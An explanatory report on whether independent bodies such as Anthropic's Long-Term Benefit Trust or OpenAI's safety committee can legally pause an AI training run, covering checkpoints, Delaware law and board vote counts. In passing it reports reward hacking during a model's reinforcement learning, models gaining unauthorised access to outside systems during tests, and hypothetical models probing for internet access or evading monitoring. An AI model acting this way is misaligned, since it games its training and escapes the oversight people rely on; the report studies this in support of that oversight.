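# Independent boards and the power to pause an AI training run

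## What a training run is and what it means to pause one

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) build each new model in a training run, one continuous job lasting days to months in which a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's internal numbers. Some of these companies have set up bodies meant to be independent of their managers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) that elects and removes some of the company's directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on its nonprofit's board. In principle, such a body could stop the company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

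A pause right is a recognised authority to have a training run stopped until the holder agrees to a restart. Suppose that a model in the middle of a training run begins to probe the systems around it for a way onto the internet. The managers believe they can correct the behaviour as the run continues, and stopping would set them back weeks against a competitor. An independent body with a pause right could have the run stopped anyway. Most of the powers that developers have put in writing concern release instead. A release veto keeps a finished model from users, but by itself it does not cover training or use inside the company.

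### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the cluster

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. During training, the model works through examples, and an algorithm, not an engineer, adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this process and puts the current cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

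Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. In the process, it picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. *MoFa* (2025), a study of how to predict the performance of pretraining jobs, reports that they take weeks or months and use tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic.

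Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and trains the model through practice. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the danger that would worry a board arises at this stage. Capability gains have come increasingly from work done after pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a model in RL often runs code and uses tools as well as writing text. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had for this reason counted its frontier RL runs among its highest-risk workloads.

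The chips in a cluster work in step, so a fault in one can halt the whole job. When Meta pretrained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run failed unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or once every three hours, according to *MoFa*. Engineers also interrupt runs on purpose, to change a setting or to hand the chips to another job. Companies can also stop runs for safety reasons. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its leading models twice in 2026 and resumed it both times, the second time on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

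### Checkpoints

A stopped run can resume because the software saves the run's state at intervals as checkpoints. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), which covers training on the Aurora supercomputer, describes a checkpoint as holding the weights, the training algorithm's working memory and the current step. After a stop, engineers resume from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since it was saved. A save can fail, for instance if the run loses its machines halfway through, so the Aurora team kept two checkpoints at all times.

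Saving a checkpoint need not take long. In *TierCheck*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cut the time to under 10 seconds on models of up to 40 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Llama 3's largest version has 405 billion, so the figure does not apply directly to the biggest runs. Still, a run that breaks down every three hours has to save often anyway, so an orderly stop should lose little finished work.

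A pause is reversible because the weights do not decay while the chips are idle, and the body that ordered the pause can change its mind. The developer loses time and money, sometimes a great deal of both. By contrast, a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them.

A checkpoint also lets a developer return to an earlier version of the model. A developer that catches a problem early can remove it by discarding a few days of training. Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes an example from February 2026. During the RL run for a model named Mythos Preview, the company saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn its reward without doing the task. The model was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding many disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty.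 Staff discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned this behavior, and changed the tasks that had taught it.

Pausing an RL run is more complicated because it uses two kinds of machines. Learners adjust the weights, and rollout workers run copies of the model on its tasks. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system, RobustRL, in which unaffected rollout workers can go on generating while the learner recovers from a fault. This saves time, but it also means that halting the learner freezes the weights while the model may still be running code. An order to pause an RL run therefore has to cover both the learners and the rollout workers.

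### Four things a company can pause

When a developer announces a "pause", the word can refer to any of four activities, and stopping one does not stop the others.

| What the order covers | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Changes to the model's weights | Tests and internal use of any saved version; other runs |
| Testing | Trials of what the model can do and how it behaves | Training and internal use |
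| Use inside the company | Work that employees and internal software do with the model | Training and testing |
| Public release | Customers' access | Everything inside the company |

Developers paused several kinds of work on AI models in 2026. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a long-running model from its own staff after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and later restored limited access. OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of a model called Astra.

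Internal use is the easiest thing to overlook when pausing a training run. A checkpoint can be used to run the model as well as to resume its training. Running the model requires only the weights, which the Aurora team saved separately in files an eighth the size of a full checkpoint. If a board stops only the training, the company could still use the half-trained model internally.

### Why a release veto can come too late

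A veto over a model's release protects the public only from harm that depends on the release. In summer 2026, AI models caused harm in two cases that did not depend on a decision to release anything. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, all during tests for which Anthropic had deliberately left off the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. As OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out, a model under development may also be less safe than the version customers later receive, because it may not yet have completed its safety training. Its weights also exist as files from the first checkpoint onwards, so a thief could steal them before release.

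Internal use raises a slower kind of risk. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, above all for AI research, and that a leading developer could use them to extend its lead. They found that governance of such use appeared to be absent. Customers and journalists notice problems with public products, and companies often respond, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no equivalent check on systems a company runs for itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European rules in mind, applies the company's risk process to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases".

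There is still a case for waiting until release to intervene. Release puts a model within reach of people who want to misuse it, and a veto over release would prevent most of that danger. A half-trained model also gives weaker evidence than a finished one, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. OpenAI drew a related lesson after withdrawing its long-running model, which was that limited use under monitoring had exposed failures no fixed set of tests would have caught. But that lesson depends on someone being able to halt the use once failures appear. It supports proceeding in stages, with the power to stop at each one, and gives little support to an arrangement in which a board can intervene only at the last stage.

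OpenAI accepts the point for the most capable models. Its Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, meaning a developer's written policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time, because of Astra's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

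METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies and found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment. A written condition for halting development does not settle who applies it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records intentions to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

### Who is who in the company

Shareholders own the company and normally elect its directors. The directors sit on the board, which has the final say over the company's business and appoints the chief executive. A board committee is a group of directors assigned a particular subject, such as the company's accounts or safety. Officers are the senior managers, including the chief executive, who run the company from day to day and whose instructions the engineers follow. Trustees hold property or powers under a trust and must use them for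 the purpose set out in the trust's founding document.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose. PBC status gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit, but it does not give anyone outside the board the power to pause a training run.

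### Five conditions for a working pause right

When managers dispute an independent body's order to pause a training run, the order holds only if the body has the legal power to give it, the people who hold that power are independent, they get the information they need in time, the pause is physically carried out, and the order survives the backlash.

To pause a training run, a body needs legal authority over training itself. Delaware law, which governs both companies, places a company's business under its board, so a majority of directors starts from a strong position, while a committee or a trust must be given authority. Appointment power, the authority to elect and remove directors, affects a run only through the people chosen. Trustees who hold it could replace directors who refuse to stop a run, but the run might finish before they did.

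The people who hold the power to pause a run also have to be independent of those they may need to overrule. An officer who sits on the board would be reviewing his own decision, and a director with a large shareholding could lose money from a long pause. Whether board members are independent depends less on their title than on who chose them, who pays them and who can remove them.

Board members also have to know when a run has turned dangerous. The evidence is in logs and test results that the managers' staff collect, and it can be out of date within days. The staff may also have missed it. After the incidents of July, Anthropic wrote that it had found no warning of such severe misbehaviour in its audits before release, and models have become better at telling a test from real use. Under a procedure that OpenAI described in August 2026, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes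 to show that it is false, after which the company expects them to pause the activity. No board meets that quickly, so its role in an emergency would more plausibly be to decide how long the pause lasts and on what terms the run restarts.

Physically carrying out a pause means that someone with the right access ends the job, including its rollout workers, on machines that may belong to another company. Switching off one cluster will not keep the run paused if someone can copy a saved checkpoint to another cluster and restart from it. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes a system, WeChat-YATT, that can restart a run from a checkpoint on a cluster with a different number of GPUs.

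Last, the decision to pause has to hold despite opposition. OpenAI reported that tighter security, which it had chosen for itself, had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A pause against the managers' wishes would set them, and probably many employees and investors, against the body that ordered it. If any of them can replace that body's members, or take the staff and the work elsewhere, they can restart the run once the initial anger has passed.

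## Where a board's legal power over a training run comes from

Under Delaware law, the directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI's operating company have the power to stop a training run. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the law itself or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate, which lawyers usually call the charter, is the founding document a company files with the state. Training models is part of an AI developer's business, so directors can stop a run without a special clause about training.

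If most directors do not want to pause a training run, an independent body that disagrees with them needs its own authority to order a pause. The legal form of that authority affects how quickly the body can act and how easily its opponents can take the authority away.

### How a board votes to stop a run

Under section 141(b), a board meeting is valid if a majority of all the directors attend (a quorum), and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum, and three of them could order a pause. If all seven attend, a pause takes four votes.

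A company's charter or bylaws (its internal rules) can set stricter voting rules for some board decisions. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe such a clause in Anthropic's charter as it stood before the company went public. Some matters could require the vote of either a particular director elected by investors or at least 61% of the board, which means five directors out of seven. An investors' agreement listed those matters, but it was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether a pause was among them.

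Directors can meet by telephone. They can also decide in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them consent. A chief executive who sits on the board and opposes a pause can therefore stop the board from deciding by email, but not from voting on a call.

### Why silence leaves the decision with managers

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code allows a board to direct the business without running it, and in practice directors leave most decisions to officers. Bylaws and board resolutions set the officers' duties. Section 122(5) makes any such delegation subject to the board's authority, so directors can take back a chief executive's power to start and continue training runs. Until they do, officers keep that power, and a run lasting several weeks could start and finish between two board meetings.

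Normally, a training run continues unless a majority of directors votes to stop it. A board can reverse this default by resolving, for example, that no run above a certain size may start, or continue past a certain checkpoint, without majority approval. If six directors then split evenly, the run would stop instead of continuing.

The board can also hand the decision to a committee. Section 141(c) lets a committee of one or more directors exercise nearly all the board's powers, as far as a board resolution or the bylaws allow. The exceptions are changes to the bylaws and most matters that the law reserves for a stockholders' vote, and stopping a training run is neither. So a board could authorise a single independent director to halt a run. But a committee told only to review safety and advise the board cannot order a halt.

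### Five legal forms of a pause right

The table compares five ways to give a person or body power over a run. The timings are rough, because no statute fixes them.

| Legal form | Who can use it | How fast | Who can repeal it | Who can sue if managers ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment power | Holders of shares that elect directors | Days or longer, since new directors must then vote | Whoever can amend the charter or the terms on which the holder owns the shares | The holders, but only over their right to elect and remove directors |
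| Delegated committee authority | A majority of the committee | Hours | A majority of the board, unless the charter or an outside commitment protects the committee | The company, or stockholders on its behalf |
| Consent requirement in the charter | The person or body that the charter names | Immediately, if a run needs consent to start or continue | The board and stockholders together | Stockholders and, in some cases, Delaware's attorney general |
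| Contract | The other party, or someone the contract names | Immediately on paper; weeks or more if a court has to enforce it | The parties, by agreement | The other party |
| Undertaking to an attorney general | The body that the undertaking empowers | Hours for that body; much longer for the attorney general | The company and the attorney general, by agreement | The attorney general |

Appointment power is the most indirect kind. Section 141(d) lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and section 141(k) lets the holders of those shares remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust holds a share of this kind. But the directors it elects do not have to follow its instructions, as Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Associated Press (Boston 25 News, November 2026). Trustees who disagree with a decision have to go through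 the effort of removing directors, he said, and may be unable to remove a majority. A charter could make appointment power much stronger by giving the directors elected this way more votes than the others, which section 141(d) also permits.

A committee can act quickly, but if its authority rests on a board resolution alone, the board can revoke that authority at the same meeting where the committee reports its decision. The committee's members must also be directors of the company over which it has authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so section 141(c) alone gives it no authority over the separate company that trains the models.

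A consent requirement in the charter is harder to remove. Section 141(a) lets a charter assign the board's powers to other people, so a developer's charter could require an outside panel's written consent for large runs. Changing the charter normally requires approval from both the board and the stockholders, and the charter could also let the panel veto changes to its own powers. Panel members would take on the duties that come with those powers, which might discourage people from joining.

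Such a requirement could still be slow to enforce. Under section 124, a stockholder can ask a court to stop an act beyond the company's powers, and the attorney general can seek to stop unauthorised business. But an act is not invalid just because the company lacked the power to do it. If managers finished a run without consent, the company would still have the model.

### The Moelis dispute and contracts with shareholders

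Until 2024, it was unclear whether a pause right granted by contract would be enforceable. That year a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, ruled on an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder. The agreement required the board to get the founder's approval for a long list of decisions. Many companies had signed similar agreements, but Laster held that common practice could not override section 141(a). A company that wanted to restrict its board so heavily had to do so in its charter.

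Delaware's legislature responded the same year with section 122(18), which displaced that rule for new contracts with stockholders. It allows a company, "notwithstanding" section 141(a), to promise a current or prospective stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of the stockholder or someone else. An investor in an AI developer could therefore insist that large runs proceed only with the approval of an outside safety organisation.

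The new section does not cover a contract with an organisation that owns no shares. Such a contract would rest on the company's ordinary power to make agreements, and managers could argue again that the board had signed away too much of its authority. Selling the organisation a share might solve this problem. A contract also cannot override the charter. The law governing the contract determines the remedy for a breach, and if a court awarded only money, the training run would continue.

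An undertaking to an attorney general avoids some of these weaknesses, because a public official can enforce it and the company cannot cancel it alone. OpenAI's safety committee gets part of its authority from such undertakings. Fried and Reiter doubt, though, that attorneys general will always have the will, the means or the political influence to act. The terms can also change. Gioino (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* Fried's view that OpenAI might ask the officials to modify their agreement if the agreement made it hard to sell shares to the public.

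### Would directors who paused a run lose in court?

Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests before their own. The law gives directors much more room than one OpenAI executive suggested during the company's crisis of November 2023, when he accused its directors of violating these duties by putting the company's survival at risk. Under his reading of the law, a board that stopped an expensive training run could expect to lose a lawsuit from its investors.

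Delaware courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted honestly and had no personal stake in the outcome. Investors who challenge a pause lose unless they overcome that presumption or the decision had no rational purpose. The court does not decide whether the pause was worth its cost. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or carefully chosen experts, so a board could base a pause on an outside evaluator's findings.

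Directors of a PBC have further protection. Section 365 requires them to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects, but does not set the weights. Fried and Reiter give the example of a director who assigns 20% to profit and 40% to each of the other two. A decision satisfies the director's duties if it is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. If the charter contains a common waiver of liability, as OpenAI's does, directors who fail this test would owe damages only if they had a conflict of interest.

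Suppose a board stops a run for two months, at a cost of $1 billion, after tests show the model trying to disable its monitoring software. Investors who sued would have to show that the directors had not examined the evidence, that they stood to gain personally, or that no sensible person would have approved the pause. The $1 billion loss would not prove any of these. The investors would have a better case if the board had acted on a rumour without questioning the staff, or if a director held a large stake in a competitor.

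The claim is stronger when someone wants to buy the company. Gadinis cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, so Gadinis believes the directors would have breached their duties by refusing to sell, even if they distrusted him with a public forum. He said PBC status exists to avoid this situation. A pause in training does not involve a sale, so even the directors of an ordinary corporation could defend it as protecting the company from lawsuits and lost customers.

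Some uncertainty remains because, as Fried and Reiter point out, Delaware's courts have given no guidance on how PBC directors should balance competing interests. Still, the text of section 365 strongly favours directors who investigate before they act, and it protects them equally whether they then pause the run or let it continue.

### When directors have to pay attention

A separate line of cases concerns directors who fail to supervise. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court said directors can be personally liable if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Delaware's Supreme Court applied this duty to safety in 2019, when it allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring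 food safety.

Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty*, argues that a decision to build or deploy AI triggers this oversight duty. Meson, a corporate counsel at an investment bank, bases his argument on his reading of earlier cases, which did not concern training runs. His reading is plausible for a company whose main product could cause serious harm. But *Caremark* claims are hard to win, and a plaintiff must show bad faith rather than just bad judgment. A board that received an alarming test result, discussed it and voted to continue would probably escape liability. The duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to set up a channel for warnings, but a much weaker reason to order a pause when a warning arrives.

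OpenAI's charter requires its directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most work) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests, and the charter protects them from liability for following this rule. A director therefore could not properly oppose a safety pause because of what it would cost investors, but could still oppose it on the grounds that humanity would be worse off if a less careful competitor took the lead. A court would find that judgment difficult to review.

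### Who can enforce the public purpose

A PBC's public purpose does not give the public a right to sue. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the purpose or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone who feared a dangerous run would have to buy shares or find a stockholder willing to sue.

Section 367 limits which stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so 2% was worth about $7.6 billion. According to Fried and Reiter, each of the seven founders appeared to own slightly less than 2%, so none of them could have sued alone.

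For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lower of 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million on the day the suit begins. Anthropic (2026) set the price of its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, ahead of trading on Nasdaq. At that price, the calculation is:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or 24,097 whole shares.

A 2% stake would cost far more than $2 million. Just 2% of the 980 million shares in the offering would be worth about $1.6 billion, and the company has other shares too. The $2 million threshold therefore applies, and the number of shares needed to meet it will depend on the share price. The 2% requirement applies to OpenAI's stockholders for as long as the company remains unlisted.

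Going public has made a lawsuit over Anthropic's purpose affordable for a wealthy individual, a pension fund or a group of small investors, whether they want a pause or object to one. In either case, they would have to overcome the same protection for informed and disinterested directors, so a suit would be more useful against a board that had never looked at the evidence than against one that had considered it and reached the wrong conclusion.

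### The argument over mission guardians

Even if the law permits a pause, it may be unwise to leave the decision to people whom investors cannot remove. Fried and Reiter call people "mission guardians" if they choose their own successors and can override investors to serve a social purpose. They identify only three companies that have had both such guardians and investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

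Critics of these arrangements usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Nobody can measure benefit to humanity the way accountants measure profit, so a company cannot pay guardians for achieving it, and investors cannot dismiss them for failing. Guardians may then both harm investors and set back their own mission, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

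The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board of 11, including nine independent directors who chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities.

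In June 2022, Unilever transferred the rights needed to run Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to the licensee, who can now sell the ice cream there indefinitely. The independent directors sued in July, after the transfer had closed, and settled in December without reversing it. The acquisition agreement had entitled Ben & Jerry's to seek an injunction against breaches, but an injunction could have prevented the transfer only if a court had issued it before the closing. A body with a contractual right to pause a training run would face the same problem if managers finished the run before a judge heard the case.

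Unilever later spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors. The limit removed the chair and two others, and the rest resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct. Former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes. Co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of destroying the social mission it claimed to enhance, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry's board* (2026).

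The cost to Unilever is harder to establish. Fried and Reiter put the fall in its market value around the announcement at almost $10 billion, but Unilever had also published disappointing results at about that time. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when many other things could have affected the price. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

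*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws a different lesson from Ben & Jerry's than the Harvard paper does. It argues that the structure left a parent company with different motives unchecked, and that the parent should owe the subsidiary duties similar to a director's. On this account, the independent directors had too little power. They could object to a use of the brand, but Unilever chose the chief executive who ran the company, and it could dispose of the business they were trying to control. The facts support both readings. The directors misjudged what they could achieve, and their powers were too narrow to carry out their decision.

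OpenAI's attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023 is the second example of double trouble in the Harvard paper. Two failures among three companies are too few to establish a general rule, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians will always fail. They contrast these cases with Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which are controlled by a charitable trust and a foundation. Both need the company's profits to fund their work, so their aims largely match those of investors. A safety pause sacrifices profit for a different benefit, so the success of those companies is weak evidence that a guardian could sustain one.

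Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They expect this provision, which they call a "kill switch", to restrain unreasonable trustees, and they expect investors to leave it alone when humanity is really in danger. But investors would have to recognise the danger. In the middle of a training run, the evidence may consist of a few troubling logs that managers explain away, and investors who accept the explanation would see the pause as unreasonable. They could then use the provision against the trustees in the kind of dispute for which an independent body exists.

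The two scholars concede that the kill switch makes trustees less able to protect the public, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's more secure guardians are good for society overall. They advise regulators not to rely on companies to install guardians voluntarily, since competitors without them could take up any profitable work that a more cautious company abandoned. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also emphasises external regulation of corporate AI, drawing on earlier experience with companies that profited from transformative technologies.

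## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and dismiss directors, but it has no direct power to stop a training run. Trustees who wanted a pause would need the board to order it, which takes four votes when all seven directors attend. The trust can fill three seats alone, but to fill a fourth it needs the consent of a committee that Anthropic's founders will probably control.

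### From a planned committee to a majority of the board

Anthropic planned the body as a committee in 2021 and turned it into a trust in 2023. When it closed its Series C funding round that year, the company amended its charter to create Class T, a class of shares that only the trust can hold. Its outside lawyers explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Public benefit corporation status lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but investors could normally replace directors who did. Class T lets people with no financial stake in the company choose some of the directors.

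The trust gained board seats in stages. In December 2023, a spokesperson said that the trust elected one of five directors and would eventually elect three, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The board later grew to seven. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that its appointees now made up a majority of the board.

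That majority lasted 38 days. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, stepped down on 22 May, leaving the trust with three of the six remaining directors. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, noted the departure in an online discussion of the trust. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), described who elected each board member.

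Even the April count is somewhat uncertain. loops lists Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined the board in February, as one of the trust's directors. Kingston at first assumed the same, then decided Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. If he was right, the majority included one of the managers the trust might need to overrule.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the American securities regulator on 1 June, and the full text followed on 26 October. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* The trust remained in place after the listing, but the founders gained a special share of their own, and the trust's fourth seat now comes with a condition.

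### Who the trustees are

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who built his career in global health, chairs the trust. In mid-2026, Kingston listed two other trustees: Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs, but Kingston does not list him. The Associated Press's November report, carried by Boston 25 News, refers to five trustees. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says only that the trust is intended to have five, so one or more places may have been empty when the company went public.

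Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors can replace a trustee simply by voting for someone else. The trust's expertise also depends on whom the existing trustees choose. Its early members included Paul Christiano, who has since left. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control.

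Kingston thought the trustees he listed were well qualified to judge foreign policy and economic disruption, but less qualified to judge the danger of losing control of an AI system. He noted, however, that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. If a pause were being considered, trustees who could not interpret the evidence from the training run would have to rely on the people running it or find an adviser quickly.

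The trust's share carries no right to profits, and the trust cannot sell it. Anthropic's prospectus says the arrangements minimise the trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance. Trustees therefore do not profit when a model ships on time. This makes them more independent than most company directors, but it does not give them their own staff or information. One outside proposal is that the trust should hire full-time employees whom Anthropic cannot dismiss.

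Trustees receive reports from the company, and the 2023 design also entitles them to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the business. It is unclear whether a large training run counts as such an action, and a right to be told about a decision is weaker than a right to approve it.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The classes separate a claim on the company's profits from a say in how it is run.

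| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of matters | No |
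| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |

The Class F share is the most important addition. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus for his newsletter, writes that the share's 50.1% does not shrink when the company issues more Class A shares. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can direct it. General matters include the election of every director outside Class T.

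The founders also own ordinary shares. Each will have about 1.6% of the total vote through personal holdings after the offering, according to a second article in Financial Express. If all seven vote together, their position on general matters is:

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%.

Everyone else has 38.7%. Google and Amazon, two of the company's largest backers, receive Class N shares, which carry almost no voting power. The public benefit fund to which Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock also receives Class N shares. These generally turn into Class A shares when the holder transfers them to an unrelated buyer, so some of them could gain voting power later.

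### The seventh seat

According to the Associated Press's account of the prospectus, the trust elects three directors directly, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the AP expects the founders to control. Mowshowitz, reading the same document, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. Most accounts, however, report that the trust elects a majority of the board.

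This appears to reduce the trust's power. Under the charter that loops described in October, the trust elected four directors outright, although one of those seats was vacant. The new condition applies to the seat that turns three votes into a majority. It also prevents the trustees from removing the seventh director without the committee's agreement.

The founders' influence over the committee depends on an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq usually expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. It is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. This gives her, a founder, a say over the trust's deciding seat.

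The directors whom the trust elects are less financially independent of the company than the trustees are. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, has 9,410 shares, worth about $781,000 at the offering price of $83. The second Financial Express article reports that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. His own shares are unlikely to decide a billionaire's vote, and he can't take back money he has given to the fund. Still, he would lose some money in a long pause, and the trustees would not.

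### Counting the votes on a pause

Suppose a model has started to evade its monitoring software during reinforcement learning. The trustees want the run stopped. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refuses, and the question goes to the board. The three directors elected by the trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, according to loops's list) agree with the trustees. The three elected by shareholders (Amodei, his sister Daniela and a third director) want to continue. Before the listing, the third was Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had chosen.

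| Seventh director | Votes to pause | Votes against | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat vacant | 3 | 3 | It continues |
| Supports the pause | 4 | 3 | It stops |
| Opposes the pause | 3 | 4 | It continues |
| Attends but abstains | 3 | 3 | It continues |
| Seat vacant, but Razavi supports the pause | 4 | 2 | It stops |

The run continues by default, so the trust's side loses any tied vote. It would lose by a wider margin if one of its three directors, such as Hastings, looked at the same logs and concluded that Amodei was right.

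The charter described by loops also lets the chief executive break ties. That would make no difference in this example, since a tied motion fails anyway. But if large runs needed the board's approval, Amodei could use his extra vote to approve one when the board was split. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before listing, so this rule may have changed.

A vacancy also makes it harder to hold a meeting. Unless the company's bylaws allow fewer, at least four of the six directors in office must attend, so the three who oppose a pause could block a meeting by staying away. Once a director who sides with the trust fills the seventh seat, the trust's four directors can meet without the other three.

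### How long it would take to replace directors

Trustees who lost the vote could try to change the board, perhaps starting with any of their own three directors who had voted to continue. The trust can remove and replace that director without asking the company. This would bring the trust's side back to three votes, still one short.

The trustees would then need the seventh seat, because the trust's three directors are not a majority. If the seat was empty, they could nominate a candidate who took the danger seriously, but the nominating committee could refuse. If someone already held the seat and had voted with Amodei, the committee could refuse to remove that person. A majority of the board could normally change the committee's members, but the three directors could not do so alone. The founders could therefore block the trustees for as long as they controlled the committee.

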